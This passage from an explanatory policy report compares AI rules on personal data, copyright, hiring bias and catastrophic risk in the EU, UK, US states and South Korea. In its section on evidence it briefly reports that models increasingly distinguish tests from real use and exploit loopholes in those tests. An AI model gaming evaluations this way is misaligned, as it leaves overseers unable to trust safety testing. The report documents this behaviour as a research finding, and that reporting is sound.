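noyb's *AI* (2026) quotes Schrems calling the result "digital expropriation" and warns that companies could use any personal data they hold, however old, without asking. It also says the text makes any use of data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. This is an overstatement, because the article still refers to the GDPR's three-step test, and TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* (2026) reports that, under the Council's text, developing or running an AI system is not a legitimate interest in itself. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data and what alternatives it considered.

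But European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) argues that approving a whole category of activity in advance, as the clause does, may lead regulators to apply the later steps of the test less strictly. It also finds that the Council's version is broader than the Commission's in places. The Commission mentioned only the interests of the company that holds the data, so a social network that licensed its users' posts to a developer might not have qualified. The Council added the interests of "a third party", which covers such deals. The clause also covers "operation" as well as development, so it applies to what people type into a chatbot, including what they type about others.

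The Council also weakened the right to object. The Commission's proposal would have let the woman with the 2014 post refuse without giving a reason. Under the Council's version, she must object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer can continue if it shows compelling reasons that override hers.

The Council's position also has critics on the other side. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published in June while the clause was out of the articles, supported both Article 88c and the exemption for sensitive data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thought the Commission's original changes on training would create more problems than they solved.

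None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both may be right, since the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Trilogues can start only after that, so for now developers must still justify each use under the existing GDPR.

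The European Publishers Council objected in *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) that the EU Council's deal would give AI developers an explicit legal ground for using the data of people who had never used their services, while newspapers would still face strict limits on using their own readers' data for advertising. It also complained that AI summaries keep readers away from the articles the summaries draw on. Publishers have pursued this second complaint, which is about who gets paid for journalism, mainly through copyright.

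### Article 53's two copyright duties

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, if they can lawfully access the works and the owner has not reserved the right. For works online, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Many rights holders argue that lawmakers were not thinking of generative AI in 2019. Developers reply that training is a kind of data mining.

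Article 53 of the AI Act builds on this opt-out. Every developer of a general-purpose model, including those that give their models away, has to:

- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training

According to the Act's recitals, the policy must also cover training outside the EU, so that developers can't avoid European copyright rules by training in a country with weaker ones. American companies dispute that the EU has authority over training abroad, and a recital is not legally binding on its own.

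An illustrator who sells her work through her own website can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. But if a client's site shows the same drawings without an opt-out, crawlers can still collect them there. She also can't easily find out whether a developer has used her work. The Commission's template for the training-data summary, published in July 2025, requires larger developers to name their main datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. A developer that collected content from a million domains would list 100,000 of them, which would probably include every big newspaper but not her site.

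The AI Office checks whether a developer has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but leaves national courts to decide whether the developer infringed the copyright in particular works. The policy therefore mostly gives rights holders a document to quote when they sue, and the summary helps them decide whom to sue.

### The Code's copyright chapter

The Code of Practice was supposed to turn the first duty into practical steps. The hardest question concerned data that a developer had not collected itself. Developers often start from datasets that others have compiled from the web, and they may never know if a compiler ignored the illustrator's opt-out.

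Under the second draft (December 2024), signatories were expected to check such datasets for copyright compliance. Google, Microsoft and BusinessEurope objected to the draft's copyright demands. The third draft (March 2025) required signatories to make only "reasonable efforts" to learn whether whoever collected the data had followed robots.txt. The table compares the third draft with the final text of July 2025.

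| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that others compiled | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No separate measure |
| Opt-outs expressed in other ways | "Best efforts" to identify and respect them | Respect them if they follow a recognised standard or are widely adopted |
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid collecting from them | Avoid sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe persistently |
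| Copying in the model's answers | "Reasonable efforts" to limit the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it |

The companies won on datasets, where the drafters softened the check and then dropped it. The final text is firmer than the third draft on the other three points. A developer has a practical excuse for not checking an old dataset, because the people who compiled it may have kept no record of the opt-outs that existed at the time. But the developer could choose another dataset, and a rule that rewards developers for not checking is hard to defend. OpenAI made a similar complaint in 2022 about a clause that would have penalised developers for studying misuse.

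On 28 March 2025 a large coalition of European authors', performers' and publishers' organisations declared that no code would be better than the third draft. They thought it misread copyright law, which requires people to respect an opt-out, not just try to. Their legal point was valid but limited, because the Code cannot change copyright law, and a developer that makes reasonable efforts but still infringes remains liable to the owner. The danger was that regulators and judges might come to treat reasonable efforts as good enough. Rights holders called the final version a missed opportunity.

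Google signed the Code in July 2025, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that "departures from EU copyright law" could slow the development of AI in Europe. He meant that the rules asked for too much. The other side also said the Code departed from that law, but by asking for too little.

In November 2025, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, the Munich regional court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that the data mining exception did not cover such copying. The wording of the Code matters less than the law behind it, because a developer can fully follow robots.txt and still lose on those grounds.

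### The British opt-out

The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive, and its own exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out, and to make them more open about what they used. It asked for comments by 25 February 2025.

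Neither side liked the opt-out proposal. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios on the day the consultation closed. OpenAI and Google wanted a broader exception, and OpenAI argued that Europe's experience had shown opt-outs were difficult to apply. A year earlier, it had told a House of Lords committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. Under an opt-out, an illustrator must find and use the right signal for every copy of her work, while a developer must recognise many different signals and can't easily undo training when someone opts out late.

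The dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had little to do with copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed versions of these amendments several times, and the Commons removed them each time. The bill became law in June 2025 without a disclosure requirement. Instead, the government promised to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

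More than 11,000 people and organisations had answered the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% chose the compromise the government preferred. These figures do not measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government reported that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option and put off changing the law. Creators had blocked the exception but did not get the disclosure rule they wanted.

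### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no exception for data mining. Courts decide whether unlicensed copying is "fair use" by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that produces something new, which judges call "transformative", is more likely to qualify than one that replaces the original.

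In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect this defence for training. OpenAI warned that the race with China would otherwise be effectively over, and Google asked for "balanced" copyright rules that would let developers use public material without lengthy negotiations. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention copyright, although President Trump said at its launch that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. The White House framework of March 2026 left the question to the courts but said the administration considered training lawful.

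The US Copyright Office had been more sceptical. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that some training would be fair use, but that copying works on a large scale to make competing products, especially copying from pirated sources, probably would not. President Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, a day later, and critics linked her dismissal to the report. The report may not have been the reason, since he had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before he dismissed her.

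In the courts, three early rulings went different ways:

- In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to chatbots.
- In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.
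- Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He thought they had argued their case badly, and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

The two June judges disagreed about what counts as harm to an author. Judge Alsup thought an author had no more right to complain about a model than about schoolchildren who learn to write from her books. Judge Chhabria found this comparison unconvincing because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can quickly produce countless competing books. The difference will matter a great deal to the illustrator, because her clients may well stop ordering new drawings even if they never want copies of her old ones.

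Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It had won on training itself, so the settlement does not establish that training requires a licence, but it shows how expensive careless collection can be. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, which could have reached $72 billion for 480,000 books.

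### Why copyright was fought harder

The size of the possible damages explains much of the intensity of lobbying over copyright. The largest fine for a first violation of New York's or Illinois's law on catastrophic risk is $1 million, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in a copyright case over books. Copyright owners also know which works they own and can sue without waiting for a regulator. Women whom a hiring tool ranks unfairly usually don't know it, and each has only a small claim.

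Rights holders were also organised long before AI, with music societies, publishers and film studios employing lobbyists and lawyers to defend copyright. Their cause is popular too, and most of the public comments on the AI Action Plan were about it. Privacy groups have skilled lawyers, and noyb has won large cases, but the people it defends have no industry to represent them and no price for their data. For example, a Facebook user can't sell Meta a licence for her posts.

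Developers had more to lose here than on most other subjects. A company can pass the cost of a hiring rule on to its customers or wait for a delay, but it can't train a leading model without data, and getting permission to use that data would mean negotiating with thousands of owners. Copyright was therefore one of the few issues on which OpenAI and Google asked for a right as well as lighter duties.

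Copyright owners' organised opposition did not produce stricter laws. In Britain and the United States, owners and developers mostly blocked each other, and developers kept training their models in the meantime. Owners did gain bargaining power. In 2024, OpenAI signed a licensing agreement with News Corp that the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Licences on that scale go to owners with large archives and the means to sue, which individual illustrators lack.

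## How regulators weigh present harms against rare catastrophes

Regulators have no price for an unfair rejection letter or a small chance of a biological attack, but they must decide how much effort to devote to each. They seldom publish a ranking. In practice, the priority each risk gets depends on how a law defines risk, the smallest harm it covers, the models it applies to, the evidence officials need before they act, and the agency that enforces it.

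### How the details of a law rank harms

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act does not say how to combine them, but the usual way is to multiply. In principle, a harm can then rank high either because it is common or because it is severe. But multiplying requires a figure for probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an event that has never happened. Officials have to use their judgment instead, and the Code of Practice reflects such a judgment in making loss of control one of the four risks that signatories must always assess.

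Three American state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but none of the laws states how probable the catastrophe must be.

A minimum like this shows developers which disasters to plan for, but it excludes harm spread thinly over many people. If hiring tools cost a million women $2,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $2 billion, twice the minimum. The laws would not apply, because lost pay is not property damage and the loss comes from a million separate decisions. They also would not apply to a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 40 people every year.

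The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has no such minimum. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a single death qualifies, as does a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. An unfair rejection that broke discrimination law could therefore qualify. The drawback is that officials who receive thousands of small reports may overlook the one that warns of a disaster.

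Compute thresholds measure neither probability nor severity, and they favour harms that grow with a model's abilities over harms like biased hiring.

Regulators' priorities also depend on which agency has the legal power to act. Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its law, and California's developers report incidents to the state's emergency services office. These agencies prepare for disasters and have little reason to look for unfair hiring. In the EU, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It can inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €20 billion. The software firm in the hiring example would normally answer to a national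 authority instead, and many governments set theirs up late.

### A frequent small harm and a rare disaster

Suppose a regulator compares two harms over the next five years. Biased hiring tools will almost certainly cost a million people $2,000 each. A cyberattack that uses AI might cause $100 billion in damage, but experts disagree about whether its probability is 1% or 10%. These numbers are invented.

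| Harm | Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | $2 billion | 100% | $2 billion |
| Cyberattack, low estimate | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| Cyberattack, high estimate | $100 billion | 10% | $10 billion |

If the cyberattack has a 1% probability, biased hiring causes twice as much expected harm, but at 10% the cyberattack causes five times as much as biased hiring. The ranking reverses at 2%, and the regulator cannot use records of past attacks on this scale to determine whether the probability is above or below that.

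The state laws cover the cyberattack but not the hiring tools at either probability, even when the hiring tools do more expected damage.

A rule can sometimes do more about the less serious harm. Suppose a duty to test hiring tools would prevent half the losses, saving $1 billion. A duty on model developers might reduce the chance of the cyberattack by a tenth, which is worth $1 billion if the chance was 10% but only $100 million if it was 1%. Even on the high estimate, the two duties do equal good, so the regulator should start with the cheaper one. It may be able to impose both, since software firms would pay for one and model developers for the other.

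Expected loss also leaves out factors a regulator may reasonably care about. Some disasters are irreversible, which is a reason to spend more on preventing them than their expected loss alone would justify. On the other hand, losses from biased hiring fall repeatedly on the same groups, and losing $2,000 matters more to a poor applicant than to a rich one.

### What 272 experts expected

No historical record gives the probability of an unprecedented disaster, so researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and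 November 2025.

The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each category, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

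The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five categories with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
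| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, five were still above 10%. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Misaligned AI was at 9%.

The result for inequality and unemployment is at odds with lawmakers' response to job losses, which has mostly been to ask for reports and studies. Experts attributed the persistence of this risk to existing inequality and to the gains that go to owners of AI systems. A developer's safety team cannot fix either problem, and a law requiring developers to test their models would not address either one.

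The 11% for unemployment and the 12% for weapons may describe very different events. A loss of $100 billion shared among 100 million workers is $1,000 each, which is serious, but few people would equate it with a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may treat unequal harms as equal. They first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Raising it further would probably have lowered the figure for unemployment more than the one for weapons.

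The percentages are also averages of opinion, and the experts who gave them may worry more than most, since some nominated themselves. Of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, all of them specialists in it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

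Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. That is a reasonable standard for such uncertain events, but a factor of ten was enough to reverse the ranking in the worked example. The study is therefore better evidence that experts take all these risks seriously than it is evidence of which risk should come first.

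It also gives little help in choosing between rules. The researchers did not define the pragmatic safeguards, so one expert may have imagined outside audits and another a tax on data centres. They did not ask which measures would work or how much each would cost.

The experts agreed more on who should act. They considered users and the public most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility for nearly every risk. This supports regulating models as well as their uses, though assigning responsibility is as much a judgment about fairness as a finding of fact.

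### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who say that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms often add that AI companies benefit when people worry about the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps. Talk of extinction must produce the effects that critics describe, such as more hype and investment, and those effects must draw effort away from present harms, which requires separate evidence.

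The critics could mean that the public stops caring about present harms, that companies stop working on them or that lawmakers stop regulating them. The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read headlines about present harms such as bias, a third read headlines about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

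Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them care less about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

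These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not divert readers' concern from one risk to another. They do not settle whether diversion happens in parliaments, because a committee that spends months on one bill has less time for others, while a reader can worry about two risks at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

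CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the digital rights group, made a narrower objection to the first draft of the Code of Practice. It expected developers to concentrate on the risks the Code named and to have little money left for others, especially if they were small. The draft listed cyberattacks and weapons first, although CDT Europe saw little evidence that AI models made either much worse than existing technology did. Discrimination came last, despite what the group called a "wealth of research" on bias in current models. CDT Europe asked the drafters to list the best-documented risks first or state that the order meant nothing.

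The evidence on cyberattacks and weapons has grown since then. Attackers now use AI tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. However, CDT Europe's evidence on discrimination is still valid, and the final Code left discrimination off the mandatory list.

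Research on AI safety does not show the same ranking. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. False information and discrimination were the most common safety subjects, followed by malicious uses, including weapons and cyberattacks. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with the effects of AI on users' minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills. These were the most neglected harms, and they are also present ones. Paper counts don't measure how much companies spend on each subject, but Chalkidis and Søgaard think companies prioritize risks the law covers, which would make a mandatory list as influential as CDT Europe feared.

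Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, are more suspicious of companies' motives, though they write about safety techniques rather than talk of catastrophe. They argue that companies present their tests of models as rigorous enough to rely on but too new for lawmakers to write into binding rules. Both claims favour voluntary standards that the companies control. Yew and Judge also describe companies paying for research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

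Yew and Judge's examples also show that companies can use present harms to resist rules as easily as future ones. They cite research on the period around 2018, when technology companies facing regulation promoted voluntary principles on bias and fairness. They also note that Google told EU officials that privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it suggested that California regulate biased hiring and leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

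Three states have passed binding laws on catastrophic risk since Yew and Judge wrote, so lawmakers did not settle for voluntary standards. But those laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own plans, which is close to the outcome Yew and Judge warned about.

Recent legislation gives only limited support to the claim that concern about catastrophe diverts regulators from present harms. Governor Newsom signed California's law on catastrophic risk in September 2025 and vetoed its bill on automated decisions at work the following month. But he objected to the bill's burden on businesses, and critics of Colorado's original act made the same objection. Both measures would probably have met this opposition even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Code of Practice is the strongest evidence of diversion, because its drafters kept loss of control on the mandatory list of risks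 and removed discrimination. Even so, Google and Microsoft had asked for the removal, and the drafters had a legal argument for it.

### How much evidence to require

Each side of this dispute accuses the other of acting on weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

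Developers have mostly warned against acting too early. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, asking California not to "legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge cite Stephen Casper and colleagues, who compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the delaying tactics of the tobacco industry and opponents of climate rules. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which asked for some binding rules immediately. It applies better to companies that want research instead of rules.

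Waiting to regulate makes sense only if the evidence will improve in the meantime. The evidence on cyberattacks has improved. For other dangerous abilities, Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Waiting for more evidence also costs money. In the worked example, a two-year delay would cost job applicants $800 million, and expected losses from cyberattacks over the same period would be about $400 million on the low estimate and $4 billion on the high one. A rule could not prevent all of these losses, but regulators should ask whether the evidence is worth the losses a rule could prevent in the meantime.

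The kind of evidence officials accept also leads them to give some harms more weight than others. Tran and colleagues write that President Biden committed agencies to the "best available science and data" in a 2021 memorandum. President Trump withdrew it in 2025 and ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Research on a hiring tool can easily meet that standard, because others can repeat a test with paired CVs, but nobody can reproduce a catastrophe that has not happened. The Code of Practice relies on the precautionary principle for such dangers instead.

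More research may not end the argument. Tran and colleagues cite a study that found only 5% of the scientific papers cited by American congressional committees and think tanks were used by both political sides.

Companies also hold much of the missing evidence. Developers know how their models performed in safety tests, and employers know whom their software rejected. If officials need proof before they can require records, companies that keep no records will escape regulation. A sensible first step is therefore to require records through incident reports, audits or impact assessments. These requirements cost less than a ban on releasing a model, and lawmakers can drop them if a danger turns out to be small.

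American states have required more evidence from companies about catastrophic risks than about hiring. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to report incidents, but Colorado abolished its impact assessments, which covered hiring, before any company had to write one. Catastrophic risk does need more evidence, but officials could act on evidence of unfair hiring much sooner because the harm is already happening and the test for it is simple.

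### The final rules

Regulators also rank harms through the deadlines and fines they set. The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's duties on hiring tools by sixteen months but left those on model developers in place. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension.

The EU's highest fines, however, apply to practices that it bans, which now include AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. These fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that fails to assess systemic risks can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the same maximum for a company that fails to tell people they are talking to a machine. In the American states, the largest fines for catastrophic risk are far smaller.

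South Korea instead regulates both sensitive uses such as hiring and the most powerful models in one national law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using certain kinds of AI, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. Developers of models above a government-set threshold of 10^26 operations have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law covers more kinds of harm than any American state law on catastrophic risk, but its maximum fine is trivial for a large developer.

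In the table, each EU fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company.

| Harm | Place | Who is bound | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring | EU | Makers and users of hiring tools | Manage risks, check data, oversee the tool | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Unfair hiring | Colorado | Companies whose tools materially influence decisions | Notice, records, human review | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Action by the attorney general |
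| Unfair hiring | California | Employers whose tools replace human judgment, or nearly do | Notice and, in some cases, an opt-out | 1 January 2027 | About $8,000 for each intentional violation |
| Job loss | New York | Employers announcing mass layoffs | State whether automation contributed | 2025 | None specific to AI |
| Misuse of personal data | EU | Any company using the data | Have a legal ground, respect valid objections | 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
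| Unlicensed copying | EU | All developers of general-purpose models | Copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Unlicensed copying | United States | Anyone who copies a protected work | Get a licence, unless the copying is fair use | Existing law | $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work |
| Intimate images without consent | EU | Makers and users of systems that generate them | Stop selling or using such systems | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
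| Systemic risk | EU | Developers of the most capable models | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Catastrophe | California | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | January 2026 | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | New York | Same as California | Same, with faster reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
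| Catastrophe | Illinois | Same as California | Same as New York, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Unfair decisions and dangers from the largest models | South Korea | Providers of high-impact systems and the largest models | Notify users, manage risks | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
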